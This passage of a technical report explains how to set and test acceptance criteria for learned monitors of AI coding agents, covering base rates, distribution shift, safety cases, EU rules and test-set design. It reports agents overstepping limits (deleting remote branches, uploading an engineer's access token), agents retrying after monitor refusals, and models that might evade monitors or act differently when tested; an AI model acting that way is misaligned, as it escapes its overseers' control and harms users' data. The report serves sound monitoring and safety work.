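# Acceptance criteria for learned monitors of AI systems under distribution shift

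## What a learned monitor is and what it means to accept one

A learned monitor is a trained or prompted model that scores the inputs, reasoning, actions or internal activity of another AI system, called the monitored model, for signs of a specified problem. Developers use monitors to catch people who misuse a model, such as by asking for help with a cyberattack, and to catch models that do something their users never approved.

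Unapproved actions matter most with coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. An agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

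A monitor makes mistakes too, so somebody has to decide when to rely on it. An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies what evidence is enough to rely on the monitor, for what use and under what conditions. Such a rule is hard to write mainly because true problem cases are rare and the monitored traffic keeps changing after the test.

### Probes, classifiers and reviewers

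An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes internally for each piece of text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has already produced the activations during normal operation (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

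A fine-tuned safety classifier is a separate language model that a developer has trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several that Anthropic built from its small Claude Haiku models to block requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

A prompted language-model reviewer needs no additional training. The developer gives a general-purpose model written instructions and a record of what the agent did, and asks for a verdict. The wording of the instructions is therefore part of the monitor. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested the effect of wording on 2,643 agent actions labelled against 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised recall, the share of true problem cases caught, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on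 all 23 models available for the comparison. Beno works for a vendor of approval software and the actions were synthetic, but the effect is large enough that a reviewer with an edited prompt should be treated as a different monitor.

In practice, the kinds of monitor differ in how much labelled data and computing they need. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, point out that a prompted reviewer can work without labelled examples but uses extra computing on every case. A probe adds almost no computing at run time but may need a lot of labelled data first.

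*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on one task, spotting conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes roughly matched medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. With each monitor allowed to flag 1% of the harmless cases, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The paper concluded that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

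Many developers chain monitors together, so that one that uses little compute screens everything and one that uses more checks whatever the first flags. The chain's error rates can differ greatly from those of a single monitor in it. In Anthropic's coding-agent monitor, the fast first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real overeager actions. Adding a slower reasoning step cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because developers deploy the whole chain, an acceptance decision has to cover the whole chain.

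### From a score to an alert

Most monitors produce a score *s*, and the developer picks a threshold *t* so that the monitor raises an alert when *s* > *t*. Raising *t* reduces false alarms but increases misses. Some prompted reviewers return only a yes or a no, so the developer sets this trade-off through the instructions instead. Anthropic, for example, tells its fast filter to lean towards blocking.

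Developers often set the threshold to keep false alarms within a chosen limit. Cunningham and colleagues tuned classifiers in their earlier designs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a reference collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a test where it blocked nothing. They had to measure the live rate separately because live users send a different mix of messages from the one in a reference collection.

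A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. A coding session may contain dozens of actions, and a monitor that scores each action has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each of *n* independent chances has a false-alarm rate of *p*, the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole task is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 40.1% when *p* = 5% and *n* = 10. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per action, so the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm would be higher.

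### Ten million sessions, a hundred true events

A hypothetical company's monitor screens 10 million coding-agent sessions a month. About 100 of them contain an unauthorised action, and the company can tolerate missing at most 5 of those. Each session counts as one case, so all rates below are per session. Prevalence, the share of all cases that are true problems, is about 0.001%.

Suppose the monitor just meets the requirement. Its miss rate, the share of true problem cases it does not flag, is 5%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 0.1%. An average month then looks like this:

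| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless session | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,095 | about 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. Its four inner cells are the true positives (95), false negatives (5), false positives (about 10,000) and true negatives. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real problems, is 95 out of 10,095, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would open about 106 flagged sessions for each real problem found.

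Now put the same monitor, with the same threshold, through a test set of 1,000 problem sessions and 1,000 harmless ones. It catches 950 of the first group and flags 1 of the second. Precision is 950 out of 951, or 99.9%. The monitor has not changed at all between the two calculations. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language-model agents, gives the general formula, which in the terms used here is:

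precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Balanced test sets are common (McKenzie and colleagues split theirs half and half) and are a sensible way to collect enough problem cases, but it is a mistake to assume the same precision in live use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's measured precision on three pools of data. Precision averaged 95.5% on the two pools where 100% and 82% of cases were positive, but was 18.3% on the third, where 10.5% were positive. The formula, given the third pool's prevalence and recall, predicted 17.7%.

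In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. At the invented company, a monitor with no misses would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99% if the number of false alarms stayed the same. To make half of all alerts genuine, the company would have to cut false alarms to about 95 a month, or one in every 105,000 harmless sessions.

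Published false-alarm rates are often far above that. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a rate of 4.3% on safety benchmarks for the smaller version of an open-weight classifier, which would mean about 430,000 false alerts a month here. Benchmark prompts may well be harder to judge than ordinary coding sessions, so the rate in live use could be lower, but knowing that requires measuring it.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) reasonably argues that the acceptable level of precision depends on how much burden an intervention imposes and what harm it prevents. For example, ten thousand alerts may be acceptable if each one triggers an automatic second check, but not if each one interrupts an engineer.

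Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is misleading at this prevalence. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that accuracy can stay high while a monitor misses much of the risk, because the monitor correctly passes so many harmless cases. In the example, a monitor that never raises an alert is 99.999% accurate, while the monitor that catches 95 of the 100 unauthorised actions is 99.9% accurate.

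### How live traffic comes to differ from the test

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases the monitor was tested on and the cases it is used on. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts shifts in medical data into three types, and the definitions also apply to coding agents.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. For example, the company might open its agent to database engineers, whose sessions contain many commands that were rare in the test set. The rule for what counts as unauthorised would not change.

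Label shift means that the prevalence of problem cases changes, while what each class looks like stays the same. Suppose the agent starts to take more initiative, and unauthorised actions rise from 100 a month to 300, all of familiar types. The miss rate is still 5%, but the company now misses 15 a month, which exceeds its own limit. Precision has also risen, to about 2.8%, so anyone watching only precision would think things had improved.

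Concept shift (Dolin and colleagues call it concept drift) means that the same input should now get a different label. For example, if a company used to let agents push code directly to the main branch but now forbids it, a monitor trained on the old labels will pass sessions that are now violations.

Monitors of AI systems face two further sources of shift. One is that developers update the monitored model. This is a particular problem for probes, because an update can change the activations even when users' inputs stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models, froze the probes, and retested them after twelve kinds of model update. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision,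 reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of the combinations tested, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning.

The other source is adaptation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that adversaries will develop new attacks against defences that used to work. The monitored model may adapt as well. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its reviewer reads, so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into approving something. This precaution is weaker evidence than a documented case of a model learning to evade its monitor in use. But the design also returns each refusal to the agent with a reason and lets it try again, stopping it after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total. Some of the actions the monitor scores are therefore retries shaped partly by its earlier verdicts, and a test set collected before launch contains none of these.

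### What "accepted" should mean

People say that a monitor "works" when they mean one of three rather different things.

They may mean that it did well on a benchmark. This is the weakest claim, and sometimes a benchmark score is almost no guide to how well the monitor's alerts will work. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent would obey hostile instructions planted in the data it reads. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent made an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so treats the evidence as insufficient, but zero out of 38 is still far worse than one would expect from an AUROC of 0.922. Such a gap is possible because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while the company will run the monitor at only one.

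A stronger claim is that the monitor met an acceptance criterion under stated conditions. Such a claim specifies the version of the monitor, the threshold, the population of sessions, the permitted error rates and the result. The result depends heavily on these conditions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks built to defeat its coding-agent monitor, and warns readers not to take that as the miss rate on real traffic. In a separate study described in the same post, the monitor missed 11% of planted dangerous commands. The 17% in Anthropic's earlier post came from 52 real cases. These figures can all be right, because the cases differed and Anthropic changed the monitor between measurements. All three exceed the invented company's 5% limit, but they weren't measured on that company's traffic.

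The idea of passing a monitor under stated conditions comes from acceptance sampling in manufacturing, where a buyer inspects a random sample from a delivery and accepts or rejects the whole lot by a rule agreed beforehand. Unlike a delivery of bolts, coding-agent traffic changes after the test.

So the claim that the company may rely on the monitor now needs new evidence. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend checking deep-learning systems while they run, because these systems often fall short in use after excellent initial tests and developers cannot feasibly build test cases for every shift in advance. Factories have long done something similar, called process control. They keep measuring their products and investigate when the measurements leave set limits, typically using control charts.

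Before launch, the company decides what the monitor must achieve, builds a test set, freezes the monitor, and tests it at a fixed threshold. It then checks the monitor's calibration, estimates how often the monitor misses rare events, and tests it under changed conditions. After launch, the company works out what it can learn about the monitor's performance from live data, watches for change, and responds to alarms by either repairing the monitor and accepting it again or withdrawing it.

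## Deciding what the monitor must achieve

The hypothetical company's limit of 5 missed unauthorised actions a month is a judgement about how much harm the company and its users can bear, which testing cannot determine. The company can calculate the permitted miss rate from that limit, but first it has to settle which actions are unauthorised, how to count them, and what happens when the monitor raises an alert.

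### The event and the unit

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a summary of the UK government's AI Security Institute's advice to developers, starts with a stated requirement. A developer can base this on its usage policy. For example, if the policy bans malicious cyberattacks, the requirement can be that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The institute also finds it valuable to state who the safeguards are meant to stop and any assumptions.

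That example is still too vague to test against. Two labellers could disagree about whether scanning a server for weaknesses is malicious. Read literally, the requirement also allows no misses.

The company therefore needs a definition that labellers can apply to a session record. For example, an unauthorised action might be one that changes, deletes or sends data outside the task when neither the user nor a written company rule allowed it. The company also needs to decide borderline cases, such as whether an attempt to delete a branch counts if it fails because the agent lacks permission. Counting failed attempts would raise the monthly total above 100 and change what the test set should contain.

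The events also differ in severity. Suppose 10 of the 100 expose a password or access token. A monitor that missed 5 of those and none of the others would have an overall miss rate of 5%, yet it would miss half of the most damaging cases. The company could set a separate miss-rate limit for these cases. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that developers break down safeguard performance by category of biological risk.

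The unit to count can be a token (the word fragment that a language model reads and writes), a turn, a session, or a campaign (a series of sessions with a single aim). The choice affects the miss rate as well as the false-alarm rate. For example, a monitor might miss 20% of unauthorised actions. In a session with three such actions, it would miss all three only 0.8% of the time if the misses were independent, but 20% of the time if whatever hid the first action also hid the others.

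For deliberate misuse, the campaign is usually the better unit, because a person whose request is blocked can try again. With 20 independent attempts and a 5% chance of getting past the monitor each time, the chance of at least one success is 64%. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for retries by defining a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of effort by a novice, and by measuring how long people need to get past the safeguards instead of the share of requests that get through. The invented company is mainly worried about an agent that oversteps, not a persistent attacker, so it can reasonably keep the session as its unit.

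### What an alert does

A blocking monitor holds an action until it passes a check. This prevents harm in every case the monitor catches, but each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. A monitor that pages a person lets the agent carry on in the meantime, so harm still occurs if the agent finishes before the person steps in. A monitor used only for audits afterwards prevents none of the harm it finds, although it can show which files to restore and which permissions to withdraw.

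The same miss rate therefore gives different amounts of safety depending on the monitor's role. From here on, the invented company's monitor pauses a flagged session before the suspect action runs, and a reviewer decides whether the session may continue.

### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

The company can now connect its harm limit to the monitor's miss rate:

expected unstopped harms = cases × prevalence × miss rate × chance that no other safeguard acts

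With 10 million sessions a month and a prevalence of 0.001%, the company can expect 100 unauthorised actions a month. It decides to give no credit to other safeguards, so the last term is 1. To keep expected unstopped harms at or below 5 a month, the miss rate can be at most 5 ÷ (100 × 1), or 5%.

If the company had good evidence that backups and branch protection would stop half of what the monitor misses, the last term would be 0.5 and the permitted miss rate would double to 10%. Halving that term loosens the requirement as much as doubling the harm limit would, so its value needs evidence as good as the evidence for the miss rate.

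The prevalence is also an estimate, and it is probably too low if it comes only from incidents that somebody noticed. A company that thought the true number might be as high as 125 a month could set the miss rate at 4% to leave a margin.

The formula gives an average. With a miss rate of exactly 5% and about 100 events a month, the company would miss 6 or more in about 38% of months by chance. To keep misses at or below 5 in 95% of months, it would need a miss rate of about 2.6%. Either reading of "at most 5" is reasonable, but the company has to choose one before the test. It chooses the average, so its requirement remains 5%.

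### When two safeguards miss the same cases

Suppose the company adds a second monitor that misses 10% of unauthorised actions, and either monitor can pause a session. The two miss rates can be multiplied only if the misses are independent. In that case, 0.5% of unauthorised actions (5% × 10%) will get past both monitors, or one event every two months.

The chance that both monitors miss a case equals the first monitor's miss rate times the second's miss rate *on the cases the first has missed*. If the second monitor misses 10% of those cases, as it does overall, the combined rate is 0.5%. If it misses all of them, the combined rate is 5% and the second monitor catches nothing extra. The combined rate can also fall below 0.5% when each monitor is strong where the other is weak. Even a fairly weak correlation of 0.3 between the misses raises the combined rate to about 2.5%, five times the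 rate under independence.

Some correlation between the two monitors' misses is likely. The monitors may share training data or an underlying model, both may read the same incomplete record of the session, and some cases are hard for any monitor to recognise. The company can measure the correlation by running the second monitor on cases the first has missed. This takes a lot of data, since a monitor with a 5% miss rate misses only 100 of 2,000 problem cases. Until it has such data, the company should assume that the second monitor adds nothing.

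If both monitors have to agree before anything is paused, the combined miss rate is at least 10%, and 14.5% if the misses are independent. Anthropic's two-stage monitor works like this, which helps explain why its second stage reduced false alarms but increased misses.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes early work by developers and outside researchers on turning safeguard tests into estimates of remaining risk. These estimates account for how well controls work together as well as individually. Clymer and colleagues offer one method for handling account bans, which are hard to test together with other safeguards because a banned tester stops producing data. Their testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned. The developer then adds a time penalty to their scores, based on a separate team's measurements of how long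 it takes to get around a ban.

### False alarms, delay and coverage

A low miss rate is easy to achieve if the company puts no limit on false alarms. Here, the reviewers' time limits how many false alarms the company can handle. Six reviewers who each work 150 hours a month and spend five minutes on each alert can review 10,800 alerts a month. About 95 will be real, so the monitor can raise false alarms on at most 10,705 of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions, or 0.107%. The company rounds this down to 0.1%. With only two reviewers, the limit would be 0.035%.

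At 0.1%, the team would work at about 93% of capacity. Any burst of alerts would then create a queue, and users would wait with their sessions paused. The company could hire more reviewers or reduce the permitted false-alarm rate. It could also let sessions continue after a set time, but then some unauthorised actions would go ahead despite an alert.

Late alerts count against the harm limit just as misses do. If the monitor catches 95 unauthorised actions but 2% of those alerts arrive after the action has run, about 6.9 harms a month go unstopped instead of 5. The time limit for this monitor is therefore that the alert has to arrive before the command runs. A limit in minutes would make more sense for a monitor that pages someone.

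Incomplete coverage has the same effect. If the monitor screens only 98% of sessions, perhaps because one product sends its logs in another format, the company again has about 6.9 unstopped harms. Below 95% coverage, unstopped harms would exceed the limit even if the monitor missed nothing in the sessions it screened. These figures assume that unscreened sessions are no riskier than the rest, but sessions from a new, little-tested product may well be riskier.

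### The criterion inside a safety case

The miss rate is only one step in the safety case for running the agent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe.

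For the company, the main claim would be that on average no more than 5 unauthorised actions a month go unstopped. That claim depends on several others:

- No more than about 100 sessions a month contain an unauthorised action.
- The monitor misses at most 5% of them at its chosen threshold.
- The monitor screens every session.
- Each alert arrives before the action runs, and reviewers recognise the real ones.
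- The company will notice if any of this stops being true, and will respond in time.

The acceptance test supports only the second claim, and the other claims can easily be weaker. For example, if reviewers wrongly cleared 10% of the real alerts, unstopped harms would rise to 14.5 a month even though the monitor had passed its test.

Under the AI Security Institute's principles, a developer states the requirement, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessment. It then decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough. The institute also wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence. These steps don't settle which metrics to use or what thresholds to set on them for a given level of risk, a question the institute raises in a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

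The post presents the work by Clymer and colleagues as one answer. Their example concerns an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a threshold *T* of expected harm. They calculate risk as:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant.

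The risk estimate accounts for safeguards by the time they add to an attack. A red team of paid testers tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. An attacker facing the safeguards needs that extra time to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up first. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. Testing continues after release, and the developer has a month to correct any problem the tests find. In one simulation of a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, risk took three months to exceed *T*, so a month was fast enough.

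This is a real improvement on reporting a red team's results without explaining what they mean for risk. But Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and expert assessment is the only evidence for several of the claims in the example. They also warn that the method is hard to apply where a few requests can cause serious harm, or where harm comes too quickly for the developer to respond. A coding agent can delete a repository in seconds, so having a month to respond would not help the invented company, and its simpler formula suits its problem better.

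Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have built safety cases so far, mainly because the arguments start too late. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. AI safety cases tend to take a finished model and argue that tests found nothing unacceptable. This could lead to what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the safety case merely confirms a decision the developer has already made.

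Their criticism is aimed mostly at earlier work, including that of Buhl and colleagues, and applies only partly to the misuse example. Clymer and colleagues do plan for testing and correction throughout deployment, but they start with an assistant that already has the dangerous capability and do not ask whether different training could have removed it.

The invented company could make the same mistake by treating the 100 unauthorised actions as fixed. Feakins and colleagues describe a standard order of work in which engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce what remains. If removing the agent's permission to delete shared branches prevented 40 of the 100 actions, a monitor with the same 5% miss rate would miss 3 of the remaining 60 each month. Removing a permission may also be cheaper than improving a monitor, and it is easier to verify.

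### What laws and standards fix

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring an acceptance criterion, but it leaves the number to the developer. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, covers risk management for high-risk AI systems. Developers must test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Commission's *Article 15* page also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must declare in the instructions for use.

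These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups, but the company could still usefully follow the rule about setting thresholds before testing.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, they define measurable risk tiers and explain why staying within them keeps risk acceptable. The tiers must refer to what the model can do, but developers may add other measures. The code mentions monitoring of inputs and outputs only as one example of a safeguard, and it requires safeguards to be robust enough under attack.

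Two of the code's provisions are directly useful for a monitor. The developer must include a safety margin that allows for safeguards being circumvented or switched off, and must report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the invented company, one such condition would be unauthorised actions rising above 100 a month.

The code lets developers choose their own acceptable level of risk. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the main protection is that developers must define the criteria beforehand, so they cannot relax them when a release decision is near. That only works if the criteria are precise, but the code also accepts qualitative risk estimates, such as "moderate", which can be interpreted in many ways.

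OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the code and a California law, shows how one developer uses this freedom. It defines severe harm numerically, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But its risk tiers describe model capabilities in words, and deciding whether a model has reached a tier involves "holistic judgment". One loss-of-control tier covers models that can reliably evade detection, including by monitoring of their written reasoning. A developer can use this tier to decide when to stop trusting a monitor, but it doesn't specify how good the monitor must be before then.

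Feakins and colleagues describe how engineers in older industries use safety integrity levels to decide how dependable a protective function has to be. A risk assessment gives the target level, and engineers then work out how far they must reduce the risk to meet it. In those terms, the company's monitor has to reduce risk by a factor of 20, from 100 unstopped actions to 5. The car industry has its own version in ISO 26262. Frontier AI has no established equivalent, and Feakins and colleagues count deriving safety requirements among the field's most significant challenges.

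### A fixed number or a case-by-case justification

The best argument for a fixed number is that it is hard to adjust to fit a test result. A company that has spent a year on a monitor will be tempted to accept a 7% miss rate if the test produces 7%. Shared numbers would also help outsiders because, according to GovAI, there is currently no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

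Feakins and colleagues reject turning safety cases into hard standards. Safety cases come from regulation that sets goals and lets each developer argue how it has met them, and a rigid rule would remove that flexibility. British safety regulation instead uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

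The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose a lower threshold would cut the company's misses from 5 a month to 3 but add 1,000 false alarms, which would take about 83 hours to review. The company could leave the threshold alone under a 5% rule, but the British principle would require the change unless the company could show that 83 hours of review was grossly disproportionate to the benefit of stopping two more unauthorised actions a month.

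A universal miss rate also doesn't account for the number of sessions a company has, which affects the result of the harm formula. A smaller company with 1 million sessions and the same prevalence would have only 10 unauthorised actions a month. With the same limit of 5 unstopped harms, it could accept a monitor that missed half of them. If a regulator required a 5% miss rate from both companies, the smaller one would face a requirement ten times stricter than its harm limit called for. It would make more sense for a regulator to limit the harm, or the harm per session, and let each company derive its own miss rate.

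The company should still treat the permitted miss rate it derived as fixed once testing begins. It should make any case-by-case judgements earlier, when choosing the harm limit and the assumptions behind the formula, so that a reviewer can challenge them before anyone has seen the monitor's results. After that, it should change the rate only if one of those assumptions changes. For instance, if unauthorised actions rose to 300 a month, the permitted miss rate would fall to about 1.7%, and the company would have to retest the monitor against the stricter limit.

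## Building the test set and freezing the monitor

To test the monitor against its 5% limit, the company needs sessions that contain unauthorised actions. Only about 100 such sessions occur each month, and some go unnoticed, so the company must produce most of its test cases itself. Each way of producing them leaves something out.

### Where problem cases come from

Real incidents are the most realistic test cases, but they are few (Anthropic had 52 for its coding-agent monitor) and over-represent failures that somebody noticed. If an earlier version of the monitor found most of the recorded incidents, the new version will probably catch them too, and the test will reveal little about failures that both versions miss. The company should record how it found each incident, because those found through user complaints or random checks are the most informative.

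Experts can write cases for failures that haven't happened yet. A contest can produce many cases of deliberate attacks. *CourtGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in data that an agent reads), took 5,000 test attacks from an email-based challenge whose participants had produced over 460,000. But contestants are trying to beat a defence, whereas the company's agent oversteps while trying to help. Expert-written cases are more useful to this company for rare, severe events, such as an agent publishing a password.

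Synthetic cases, which a language model writes to order, cost little and can cover many variations. However, synthetic problem cases may differ from harmless cases in some irrelevant way. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes an early version of a prompt-injection test in which the attacks were single sentences of about 20 words and the harmless documents ran to about 120. A classifier could get nearly everything right from length alone. The company can guard against this by pairing each problem session with a closely matched harmless one. For example, the agent might delete the same branch in both sessions, but at the user's request only in the harmless one.

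The company can also elicit failures by running its own agent in a test environment. It might set a task that the agent can't finish with its own permissions, leave an access token within reach, and keep the sessions in which the agent uses the token. These sessions contain the agent's real activations and habits, so they are probably the best large source of test data for a probe.

Elicited cases can be hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and one fine-tuned to misbehave after a trigger phrase may have learned an automatic response to it. Labels based on a model's written reasoning don't solve the problem. They count any deception the model doesn't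 write down as harmless, so a detector that caught only openly stated deception could get a perfect score.

This objection is less serious for the company, which defined an unauthorised action by what the agent did and what the user had allowed. A labeller can check both without knowing what the agent intended. However, elicited cases leave out any situation that nobody thought to build, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

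Holding a whole category of failure out of training shows how the monitor performs on something unfamiliar, although it does not produce new cases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The probes caught only 43% of the attacks in one held-out dataset. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remained on datasets that contained both.

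Fomin trained a new probe for each held-out dataset, so those results evaluate the training method rather than any single probe. To test the monitor it will use, the company has to permanently keep at least one category, such as leaked passwords, out of that monitor's training. Even then, the result covers only a category that someone could name.

The company should report the miss rate for each source separately. Suppose the monitor misses 4 of 200 synthetic cases and 11 of 100 elicited ones. The combined miss rate is 5%, but the rate on the elicited cases, which are more realistic, is 11%. Requiring the monitor to meet the limit on each main source would prevent a large set of easy cases from offsetting a high miss rate on realistic ones.

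Harmless cases are much easier to find. A random sample of 100,000 live sessions would contain about one unauthorised action, and a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 sessions. People would need to check only those 100 to measure the false-alarm rate accurately.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for live sessions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

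### Why related cases count for less

Suppose the company takes 30 incidents and has a language model write 10 versions of each, which gives 300 problem sessions. If the monitor misses one version of an incident, it will probably miss others in the same family. The 300 sessions therefore provide less information than 300 unrelated ones would. The standard correction is:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

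Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number in each family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. The divisor is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to survey statistics and applies it to classifiers. When families differ in size, their average size is a reasonable value for *m*.

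If *ρ* is 0.5, the company's 300 sessions carry as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent sessions. The confidence interval around the miss rate, meaning the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is about 2.3 times as wide as it would be with 300 independent sessions. All 300 would count in full if *ρ* were 0, and each family would count as a single session if it were 1.

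Writing more versions of the same incidents barely helps. With 20 versions of each, the company would have 600 sessions worth about 57 independent ones. The same number of sessions would be worth about 109 if they came from 60 incidents with 10 versions of each.

The loss can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses to each prompt, its 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407.

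Expert attacks need the same care. According to Kaur, a hundred attempts against a system count as one trial if the same person makes them all and adapts each to the result of the last. An independent trial would have to start again with a different person or a fresh random seed.

The company also has to estimate *ρ*, which is difficult because a good monitor produces few misses to compare. The company can use pilot test results or choose a cautiously high value.

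The effective sample size is useful for planning, but Kaur warns against putting it into an exact binomial calculation, which requires a whole number of independent cases. A beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary between families, is more suitable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes another option, clustered standard errors, which adjust the uncertainty for related questions. However, *GYROval* (2026) cites a warning that these errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups, and the company has 30. If possible, the company should avoid the problem by using one case from each of many unrelated incidents.

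### When the labels are wrong

Labelling mistakes can make a monitor look worse or better than it is. If a labeller marks a harmless session as unauthorised and the monitor correctly passes it, the test counts a miss. If the labeller overlooks an unauthorised action, that session is left out of the miss rate.

Suppose the company labels 1,000 sessions from its test environment, of which 300 really contain an unauthorised action. The monitor catches 285 of these and passes everything else, so its true miss rate is 5%. The labeller overlooks 20% of the real cases and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones. The labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's.

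| | Sessions | Really unauthorised | Labelled unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alert | 285 | 285 | 228 |
| Monitor did not | 715 | 15 | 26 (12 real, 14 harmless) |

The measured miss rate is 26 out of 254, or 10.2%. The company would reject a monitor that meets its requirement.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the terms used here, it is:

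true share = (labelled share − labeller's false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − labeller's miss rate − labeller's false-positive rate)

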